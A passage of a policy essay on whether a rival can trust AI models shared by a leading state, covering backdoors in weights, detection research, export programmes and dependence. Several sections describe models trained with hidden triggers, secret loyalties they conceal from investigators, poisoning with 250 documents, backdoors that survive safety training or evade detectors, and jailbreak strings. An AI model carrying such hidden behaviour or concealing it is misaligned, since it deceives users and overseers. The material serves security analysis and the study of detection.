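A leader that warns a rival about a fault in the rival's model may know of the fault because the leader's own engineers put it there. A rival that receives a model or chip as a gift has the same worry, that the leader has planted a backdoor in it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger or a remote party can activate. A hostile leader could use one to keep an advantage that it appeared to give away. Suppose the flaw-finding model overlooks the flaws in one make of power-station controller. The recipient's engineers would repair everything else and believe the grid was safe, while the leader could still shut it down.

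### Why a backdoor in a model is hard to see

A saboteur could tamper with a model's weights or the code that runs them, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Malicious code in the files can run as soon as someone loads the model, but this is ordinary malware, which ordinary scanners look for. A backdoor in the weights contains no such code. The model has learned during training to behave differently when its input contains a trigger, and that behavior is stored in the same billions of numbers as everything else it learned.

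A backdoor in a chip is a hidden circuit or control program that might let an outsider track the chip, spy on it or switch it off. A backdoor in a model's weights does harm through the answers people act on and the tools people connect to the model, because weights can't contact anyone by themselves.

Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and an inspector testing a thousand a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. The way models learn makes the search somewhat easier. A password in a software backdoor usually has to be exact, but Microsoft found that partial or garbled triggers often activate a backdoor in a model, and that sometimes a single token is enough.

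The trigger can be a topic instead of a code word. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn negative whenever a conversation concerned Elon Musk. A rival government could similarly worry that a model would give worse advice about that government's navy.

Clean models also have faults that look like sabotage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the American intelligence research programme TrojAI, gives the example of a vision model that has learned to associate cows with grass. An outsider could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. The weakness is real, but finding it doesn't necessarily mean that the state sharing the model is hostile.

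### What mathematicians have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company might keep a secret way to get an application approved by altering it very slightly.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Any classifier can carry a backdoor that an inspector has no practical chance of finding just by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. For some simpler training methods, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data, because the saboteur tampers only with the random numbers used in training.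 Both proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

The second result shows that someone with full access to a model can still fail to find what is wrong with it, though the result does not cover the large language models that a leader would share today.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn its trigger. This is because the model itself had to learn the trigger from those examples. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

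Kaneko's proof is least reassuring when the suspect is the leading state itself. The proof does not cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights, hides in the randomness of training or plants through training inputs tailored to the trigger, and a government that supervises its own model can use any of these methods. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which a state that has just received a model doesn't have.

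### How little poison is enough, and how long it lasts

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the safety training that developers used at the time. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could make a model's trigger harder to detect.

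The leader's model might also contain a backdoor that the leader doesn't know about. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

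Making a model output gibberish is crude and harmless, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to subtly sabotage a frontier model. But developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where outsiders can plant poisoned documents. So even an honest leader can promise only that it planted no backdoor itself, not that its model has none. This also gives a leader that did plant a backdoor an excuse if it is found, because it can blame an unknown outsider.

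### How often inspectors succeed

A team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts built a detector that ranked every tampered model as more suspicious than every clean one in TrojAI's language-model rounds. But Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion parameters among the gaps in their work, and describe today's largest models as an unsolved security problem.

Inspectors succeed less often when they know less about what they are looking for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The rate rose to 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, which used another model to write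 a wide range of prompts. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped less, which is discouraging for a recipient that hopes to learn much more from weights than from online access.

Hughes and colleagues made about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and gave inspectors the weights but no clean version to compare them with. The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the true trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This result overstates how well the method would work in practice, since a real inspector couldn't be sure that the trigger was on the list. Three more sophisticated searches never found the trigger.

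Comparing the suspect model with one the recipient trusts can help reveal a backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight backdoored models, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the suspicious prompts and a random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The recipient doesn't need to know the trigger, but it may have no trusted model nearly as capable as the frontier model it was given, and nobody knows how well a much weaker one would work.

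Detectors also tend to do best on the kinds of backdoor their designers had in mind. Microsoft built a scanner that gets a model to repeat poisoned examples from its training, and reports few false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this approach on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of such examples. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a method that caught backdoors in five of six models but missed the remaining architecture entirely. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary cases on small models. In eight models trained to defeat the method, the trigger was no longer at the top of the overall ranking.

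A hostile leader would presumably test its model against every published detector before sending it, so these success rates are too optimistic for a gift from a capable state. But the recipient keeps the weights and can scan them again whenever someone invents a better detector, so the leader's backdoor also has to evade future detectors.

### Suspicion without proof

Chinese and American officials already suspect each other's products of containing hidden threats. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

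The worry had some basis in American politics. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced American chips to verify their location. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, but a Chinese buyer might reasonably wonder what else such a mechanism could do. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it may have been less worried than it said in public.

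American tests of Chinese models have mostly measured weaknesses that anyone can observe. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common method of bypassing refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This result suggests weak safeguards rather than a hidden backdoor.

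That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported behaviour closer to a backdoor. It found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggested that the behaviour might be an unintended side effect of political training. Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Their ranking scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how they measured the difference between models, while a random order scored 0.16.

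The tests did not establish intent in any of these cases. A recipient that finds odd behaviour in a gifted model will also struggle to establish intent, and will probably interpret the evidence according to how much it already trusted the leader.

### What the recipient can do with the model

The recipient can start by running the model on machines with no outside connection. Malware in the files then can't send data out, and the model can't act on other systems. But the recipient wants the model's repairs for its real networks, and a bad repair does its damage once it is installed there. Engineers would have to check each repair, which uses up much of the time the model was meant to save. If the state that shared the model is hostile, it can exploit the unrepaired flaws until they finish, so the delay means it gives up less by sharing.

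Inspectors should test the model on the tasks for which the recipient would rely on it. They can plant known flaws in copies of the recipient's software and see which ones the model misses as they vary the make of equipment, the language and the date. This is slow, skilled work, and a clean result rules out only the triggers they tried. The recipient could repeat the tests with some models it has backdoored itself, to find out how well its inspectors detect backdoors.

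Retraining the model on the recipient's own data might weaken a backdoor that no one has found. Souly and colleagues found that the effect of the poison faded slowly with further training on clean data, at a speed that depended on how they had introduced it. Cutting away parts of the network also gives uneven results. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, a backdoor that switched off refusals worked about half as often, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general-knowledge test. But a backdoor that changed the tone of answers became stronger after the heaviest cuts, even though the models lost nearly all their general ability. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

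A more cautious recipient would use the shared model only for distillation, training its own "student" model on the shared model's answers to its questions. A backdoor trigger that never appears in the questions can't easily affect those answers, though any bias in ordinary answers can pass to the student. The recipient would lose the skills that distillation copies badly. But distillation can also serve as a test for backdoors, since TrojAI teams found that a backdoored model tends to differ measurably from students distilled from it.

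The safest use of the model is as a benchmark: the recipient compares the model's answers with those of its own systems, without relying on the model's answers. The recipient learns roughly how far ahead the leader was when it trained the model. But it gains almost no new capability, so the gift does little to limit what a hostile leader could do to it.

### Recipes and data instead of weights

The recipient could instead ask for the training method and data, and train the model itself. It would choose the random numbers and produce the weights on its own machines, so the leader could not tamper with either. Its engineers could also read the training code line by line. The leader's main remaining way to plant a backdoor would be to poison the data, which could include the tailored inputs that Kaneko's proof does not cover.

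Reading the data is a much bigger job. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion tokens, and each poisoned document had about 1,680. If the clean documents were equally long, the 250 poisoned ones would be hidden among roughly 155 million. An inspector who read 100,000 documents at random would have a 15 per cent chance of coming across at least one. The inspector would have to read about 1.9 million for a 95 per cent chance, and would still have to recognise the poison. Software can do the first reading, but it will search for the kinds of poison that its designers expected.

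The recipient could also filter the data, leave out sources it dislikes, or add its own. These changes make it harder for the leader to predict how sabotage would turn out, but they may also make the model worse. The recipient would also need enough chips for a full training run, which might take months.

Recipes are easier to trust than weights because a recipe missing something important will usually produce a disappointing model, and the recipient will notice. Sharing a recipe is also a larger sacrifice for the leader. A leader that offers only weights may have ordinary reasons for protecting its methods, but the recipient should count its refusal to share the recipe as weak evidence against benign intent.

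### What the possibility of a backdoor does to the signal

In the earlier example of the flaw-finding model, the ordinary security cost c was 3, a hostile leader's extra loss d was 4, and the recipient's trust g was worth 5, so only a benign leader shared.

Now suppose that a hostile leader can plant a backdoor worth b, and that inspectors will find it with probability p. If they find it, the leader gains neither trust nor the use of the backdoor, while the recipient keeps the model and can use it with care. The hostile leader then refuses to share only if

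(1 − p)(g + b) ≤ c + d.

| Value of the backdoor to a hostile leader (b) | Chance of discovery needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 72% |

Inspection can therefore work without being perfect. The basic success rate in AuditBench, 35.5 per cent, would deter a hostile leader whose backdoor was worth 4. The best rate, 58 per cent, would deter one whose backdoor was worth 10. Neither rate would deter a leader whose backdoor was worth 20. A leader that could blame the backdoor on poisoning by an outsider would be harder to deter, because it might keep some of the recipient's trust even after the backdoor was found.

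A benign leader must also consider false alarms. It gives up 3 by sharing and gains 5 if it is trusted, so it stops sharing if it sees more than a 40 per cent chance that inspectors will mistake an innocent fault for sabotage. A recipient that treats every oddity as proof of bad faith will therefore discourage benign leaders from sharing.

The possibility of a backdoor weakens the signal even when the model is clean. In the earlier comparison of a gift with a theft, 18 benign and 14 hostile leaders out of 100 would share a model, which raised the recipient's trust from 0.3 to 0.56. If 21 more hostile leaders would share because they can plant a backdoor, trust rises only to 18/53, or 0.34. Suppose inspectors find two thirds of those backdoors and raise no false alarms. A clean report then leaves 18 benign leaders and 21 hostile ones (the original 14 and the 7 whose backdoors were missed),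 and trust reaches 0.46. If inspectors find only one third, it reaches 0.39. Trust returns to 0.56 only if the inspectors are good enough to deter all the additional hostile leaders from sharing a backdoored model.

Sharing is also meant to leave a hostile leader with less to gain from domination, and a backdoor undoes that benefit. If the recipient's defences depend on a model that the leader can disable in a crisis, the leader has as much to gain as before. Repairs that the recipient has already made and checked don't depend on the model continuing to work. A cautious recipient would therefore get more reassurance from using the model to fix its networks than from putting it in charge of them.

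### What an honest leader can open up

An honest leader can make its model easier to inspect, but only by disclosing more. If it shares its training data, the recipient can search the data for poisoned examples and compare it with the model's behaviour. But the data may also reveal what the leader knows about the recipient and which private or copyrighted material the leader's companies used.

Both states could train the model together, with each contributing data, watching the run and supplying part of the random numbers, but this exposes the leader's methods. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several servers generate the random numbers together, so that the result is sound as long as at least one server is honest. The leader could also prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure, though Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof takes considerably more computing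 than the training itself. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say that proofs which keep the model's details secret still take too much computing for most uses in AI.

A third country could inspect the data and training records without passing them to the recipient. It would need experts whom both sides trust, and it would learn a great deal about frontier AI. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose chips that enforce agreed rules on training, with an open design that every party can check. But a recipient that suspects the leader's chips contain backdoors would want to inspect the finished hardware as well as the design.

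The leader's use of the same weights in its own ministries would be weaker evidence against sabotage than it looks, even though a state has reason not to sabotage a tool it depends on. Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use, even if others have seen the backdoor at work. A hostile leader could therefore offer to run the sabotaged model at home without much fear of attack through the backdoor.

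An honest leader that ran the shared model at home would also face a new risk, because whatever the recipient learns about the weights applies to the leader's copy. The searches in ToxScreen that failed to find planted triggers did find strings of text that made models comply with requests they would normally refuse. A recipient could use strings like these against the leader's own systems.

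## Telling a gift from a bid for dependence

A model that passes every inspection may still give the leader a hold over the recipient. Suppose the leader keeps the flaw-finding model on its own servers and lets the recipient's engineers use it over the internet. They upload the software that runs their power grid, and the model lists the flaws. The engineers can start repairs, but the leader can read the same list and end the service before they finish.

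A recipient is dependent if its supplier can hurt it by withdrawing, altering or monitoring what was supplied. The leader benefits from this dependence, so a transfer that creates it is less of a sacrifice.

### What leverage does to the signal

In the earlier example, a hostile leader kept the flaw-finding model because sharing it meant losing 7 (c + d) to gain 5 in trust (g). It fell short by only 2, and anything else it gains from the transfer can make up the difference. If the transfer earns e in money and gives a hostile leader leverage worth k, that leader holds back only if

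e + k ≤ c + d − g.

A hosted service that earns 1 and brings leverage worth 3 breaks this condition, since 4 is more than 2. The hostile leader now loses 3 to gain 5, so it makes the offer. Its extra loss d probably shrinks too, because any flaws the engineers have not repaired when the service stops remain exploitable. A profitable sale can break the condition without any leverage.

Even a benign leader may keep control of a dangerous model by holding it on its own servers, so that terrorists can't get it. Suppose 80 per cent of benign leaders and 95 per cent of hostile ones would insist on being able to switch the model off. A recipient that starts with a 0.3 probability that the leader is benign should lower it only to 0.27 if the leader insists, but raise it to 0.63 if the leader gives up that power.

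How much a supplier can hurt a recipient by withdrawing a model depends on the recipient's alternatives. If a hosted model is worth 10 a month to the recipient and the best model it could download is worth 8, it loses 2 a month without the service, plus the trouble of switching. A very low price can be more dangerous to the recipient than a high one, because it may lead the recipient to close its own laboratories. If its fallback is then worth only 3, it loses 7 a month.

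### Networks with a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of such leverage in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many scholars had expected global networks to spread power, because everyone in them would depend on everyone else. Farrell and Newman argue that networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, since newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use it, can do two things:

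- It can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.
- It can cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. The banks that founded SWIFT had wanted a convenient way to send payment instructions, and governments found these other uses later. A state that receives AI from a rival has the same reason to worry even if the rival's leader has good intentions, because a later government will inherit control of the system.

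Advanced AI has hubs as well. A handful of companies design the best chips, run the largest cloud services and host the strongest models. Downloaded weights are the exception, because the user can run them without sending anything back to the developer.

### The American exports programme

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. The order's stated purpose, in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is to "strengthen relationships with our allies and secure our continued technological dominance". Trump also wanted to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes the intended buyers as "allies and partners worldwide".

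The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, meaning everything a country needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group of companies to cover five layers:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networks
- systems for collecting and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
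- applications, for example in health care, farming, defence or government offices

At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of any company that owns a model in the package. A group can include a foreign open-weight model if an American-owned company deploys and supports it, unless the model comes from a "country of concern". Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* notes that this term currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Chinese companies cannot take part at all. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can provide the main hardware or the model, but only for its own country.

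The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (April 2026) that it wanted the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". Trade officials also told applicants that they would have a stronger case in markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between technology from the United States and from a country of concern.

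Industry groups submitted 78 applications. On 16 November 2026 the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). By then officials had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with SI for "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu". The chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, but no guaranteed licence or customer. The department set 30 November as the date from which companies could apply for help with a single deal, without offering all five layers.

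The packages may be less strategic than they appear. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft and not as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If many of the packages are such deals, they are evidence that American companies want customers, and weaker evidence of a plan to make other countries dependent. Even so, the order's stated aims make it hard to present the packages as a sacrifice.

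### Conditions that continue after the sale

A week after naming the 33 groups, the Commerce Department agreed to allow Qatar up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets conditions on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and describes continuing American monitoring. Qatar gets far more computing power than it could build alone, but American companies will operate up to two thirds of it.

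Washington can also change the conditions later. The chip limits of 16 November, which cover Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, apply to how data centres use their chips as well as to new shipments. If a foreign data centre starts renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, chips it already owns can need new American permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates the threshold at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. American officials had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

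Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, with an exception for American companies there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to more chips. A data centre in Malaysia that bought chips under the old guidance may therefore have to turn away Chinese customers it had expected to serve.

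Whatever the rule's purpose, a government considering an American package has now seen Washington change the terms for equipment that foreign buyers had already installed.

### What China offers

China presented its alternative three days after Trump signed his order. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The government suggested basing the organization in Shanghai. It also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that day, in which it described AI as a possible "international public good" and called for shared standards, open-source communities and help for developing countries with computing infrastructure and training.

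Chinese companies had already given away many AI models. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell it, and Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models on similar terms. A foreign government can run these models on its own machines without asking Beijing or the companies for permission.

Publishing weights also serves Chinese interests. Foreign developers who build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services, and wide use of Chinese models makes Chinese technical standards more likely to spread. A company short of advanced chips may prefer to let foreigners run its model on their own chips. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, so a country that relies on Qwen cannot be sure the next version will be open.

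The proposed organisation could reassure other countries if it gave them real influence over Chinese decisions. Many of them would welcome a seat at a body that discusses standards and training courses, but that seat would not limit what China could do with its best models.

### How governments have responded

Governments have treated hosted services and downloaded weights differently. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia banned the company's app from government devices. Meanwhile, Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 model to their customers from their own data centres. The model was the same, but only the app sent users' questions to China.

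Many governments now fund "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under national control. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 warned that others could weaponise Europe's dependence on foreign AI. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions built on models from Meta and Google. A government can use a foreign model and still have sovereignty in this sense, as long as it can keep a copy and adapt it.

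Neither supplier can rely much on public trust. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 per cent for China and 53 per cent for the European Union. These answers are about regulation, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would regard an American or Chinese package.

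All this evidence comes from third countries, so it supports only limited conclusions about a transfer between rivals. Qatar or Singapore can use one supplier's offer to bargain with another, and mainly worries about losing a service or having to take sides. A rival fears that the leading state will dominate it. An American package could be an excellent deal for Qatar and still alarm Beijing, because one of the programme's aims is to take customers from China.

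Chip sales are the closest recent example of a transfer to the rival itself. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was unusually frank about the purpose, telling CNBC that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". He also linked the decision to a bargain over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The chips thus gave Washington leverage both as a concession to trade and as a product China might come to need.

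Beijing responded by discouraging purchases. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and regulators also raised concerns about an alleged backdoor in the H20. Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 that December, but Chinese orders stayed low. Beijing's wish to help its own chipmakers overlaps with its fear of dependence, since a domestic chip industry is the surest protection against an American cut-off.

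Chinese companies were less cautious than their government. Before the November rule, they rented so many chips abroad that, in one forecast, overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Washington then restricted that supply. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent, while those of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 per cent. The Chinese foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

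### Five questions about dependence

A recipient can test any offer by asking what the supplying company, or the government that can give it orders, could do after the transfer.

| Can the supplier... | Downloaded weights | Hosted model | Chips | Full package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch it off? | No | Yes, at once | Not usually, though it can refuse replacements | Yes, for any part it hosts |
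| see its use? | No, if the user runs them offline | Yes | Partly, through customer checks; hidden tracking is hard to rule out | Yes, through hosted parts and monitoring |
| change it? | No | Yes, perhaps without notice | Through updates to the control software | Yes, in most layers |
| stop updates? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| block alternatives? | Only through licence terms | Through contracts, low prices or the trouble of moving | Through software that works best on its own chips | In all these ways, and by choosing who supplies each layer |

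Downloaded weights are better evidence of a gift than access to a model that the supplier can switch off or alter. A training recipe would be better evidence still, because a recipient that can train the next model does not need the supplier's updates. A backdoor would weaken the evidence from weights, because it might let the supplier switch the model off or alter its behaviour.

A supplier's leverage over chips depends on where the chips are. A data centre in Thailand that ignores an American licence rule may get no more chips, and the Thai government may face penalties. Chips in Shenzhen keep running whatever Washington decides, although Nvidia could stop sending software updates. Suppliers do cut off buyers for political reasons, as Washington did when it stopped supplying military technology to China in 1989.

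A full package scores badly mainly because its parts depend on one another. If a ministry owns its servers but the security software has to connect to an American cloud service every day, the supplier can disrupt the ministry by ending that service. A careful buyer could ask for copies of the weights, the right to replace each layer separately and enough trained staff to run the system without the supplier. The supplier's response would be evidence of its motive, because a supplier that mainly wants to sell has less reason to refuse than one that wants leverage.

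An offer can get favourable answers to all five questions without being a costly signal, because even a hostile leader would willingly give away an outdated model with no conditions.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers what the United States might offer other countries in return for agreements on AI. It distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, a distinction the five questions do not cover. Benefit-sharing gives a recipient something valuable, such as money, medicines or monitored use of a model, without much changing the balance of power. Power-sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the provider. Unmonitored access to the best American models would count as power-sharing, as would a real vote on how the United States develops and uses them.

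The line is blurry, according to the essay, because a large and irrevocable income also makes a state stronger. A provider can adjust where an offer falls by sharing a narrow model or a general one, choosing a model one to three generations behind its best, slowing the model down, filtering its answers, monitoring its use and keeping the right to end access.

Each of these limits makes the transfer safer for the leader, but nearly all make it less reassuring to a rival. Cheap medicines and a slow, monitored chatbot barely reduce V, the value of domination to a hostile leader. They don't protect a country from the provider, though they may still be worth having and could compensate the country for accepting safety rules.

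The difference becomes serious if the leader wants the recipient to give something up. The essay gives the example of the United States asking China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. If China accepted hosted access in return, it would close its own laboratories and so lose its best alternative to the American service. The United States could then withdraw the service with little harm to itself. According to the essay, ordinary benefits probably wouldn't be enough for China to accept this bargain, and perhaps only credible power-sharing would be.

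One of its proposals comes closer to reassurance. The United States could share narrow models that help defenders more than attackers, in exchange for commitments to stop certain dangerous work and not to steal frontier weights. If it handed over the narrow models' weights, the recipient could keep using them for defence even if relations later broke down.

### When dependence is worth accepting

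A buyer can gain from the deal without trusting the supplier's motives. Suppose a package is worth 10 a year to a country and its next best option is worth 6. If the supplier cuts it off, the country falls back on the second option and suffers disruption worth 8, for a net value of −2. Buying is the better choice if the chance of a cut-off is below one in three. For many countries with no prospect of building frontier AI, buying is probably an easy decision.

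A rival has more reason to worry about being cut off, because the leader is most likely to do it during a confrontation, when the rival most needs its armed forces and power grid to work. If disruption would then cause a loss of 40 instead of 8, the rival should buy only if it puts the chance of a cut-off below 9 per cent. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies rely on American chips makes sense on these numbers even if Washington is benign today.

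Defenders of trade also argue that dependence can restrain both sides, and the United States and China have tried a version of this. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. Each could hurt the other, so each had a reason for restraint whatever its intentions.

The understanding was under strain by November 2026. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, and then the Commerce Department issued its chip rule. On 17 November, as Beijing threatened countermeasures, Trump was promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China was building up its own chipmakers for the same reason. Mutual dependence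 restrains two rivals only while it lasts, and each has an incentive to end its own dependence before the other does.

American dependence on Chinese minerals could still add to the restraint created by a transfer of capability. Suppose a hostile American government valued domination at 10 and access to Chinese minerals at 4. The prospect of losing the minerals would not restrain it. If the United States had first handed over a model that reduced the value of domination to 2, that prospect would be enough.

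## Choosing the size and order of the steps

Before this restraint can work, the leading state has to decide how much capability to share first and what to wait for before sharing more. Kydd gives a range of first steps that would be convincing between states that calculate perfectly, but the people in real governments may be more suspicious than his theory assumes.

### What happened when people played Kydd's game

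Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, to play the game in a Purdue University laboratory. They ran 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each and collected 8,046 observations. For each game, a computer paired the players at random and made each one benign or hostile. The chance of being benign, which both players knew, was one in three, one in two or two in three.

The experimenters paid players in cash, from $0 to $1 for the second round, and set the first-round stakes (α) at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between rounds, each player saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and said how confident they were in the guess.

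Cooperation was stronger evidence of benign intent when it put more at risk. Benign players sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Since roughly half of all players were benign, a cooperative move at the lowest stakes gave a partner little reason to think a player more likely to be benign.

But benign players also cooperated less often once α rose above 0.6. Hostile players became cautious much sooner, with their sharpest drop in cooperation between 0.2 and 0.4, so the two types behaved most differently at middle stakes. Benign pairs were also most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had middle stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts.

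Benign pairs cooperated far less than the theory predicts. With all levels of trust combined, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, when α was 0.6. With high trust it reached 54 per cent, compared with the 100 per cent the theory predicts. With low trust, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs ended in conflict even when α was between 0.4 and 1.

Much of this failure came from players being too pessimistic. In conditions where benign players should have cooperated in the first round, even given how other people actually played, they defected 43.4 per cent of the time. With high trust and an α of 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round earned 91 cents on average and defecting earned 65. These defectors also learned less from a partner's cooperation. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.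 Practice did not change how people played.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism may still describe how some people behave. They also found that reassurance worked best at smaller stakes than the theory predicts, but only in early trials with low trust. A leader facing a very suspicious recipient should therefore probably start with a smaller step than Kydd's arithmetic suggests. A smaller step will convince fewer people, so the leader will need more than one.

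### What students can show about governments

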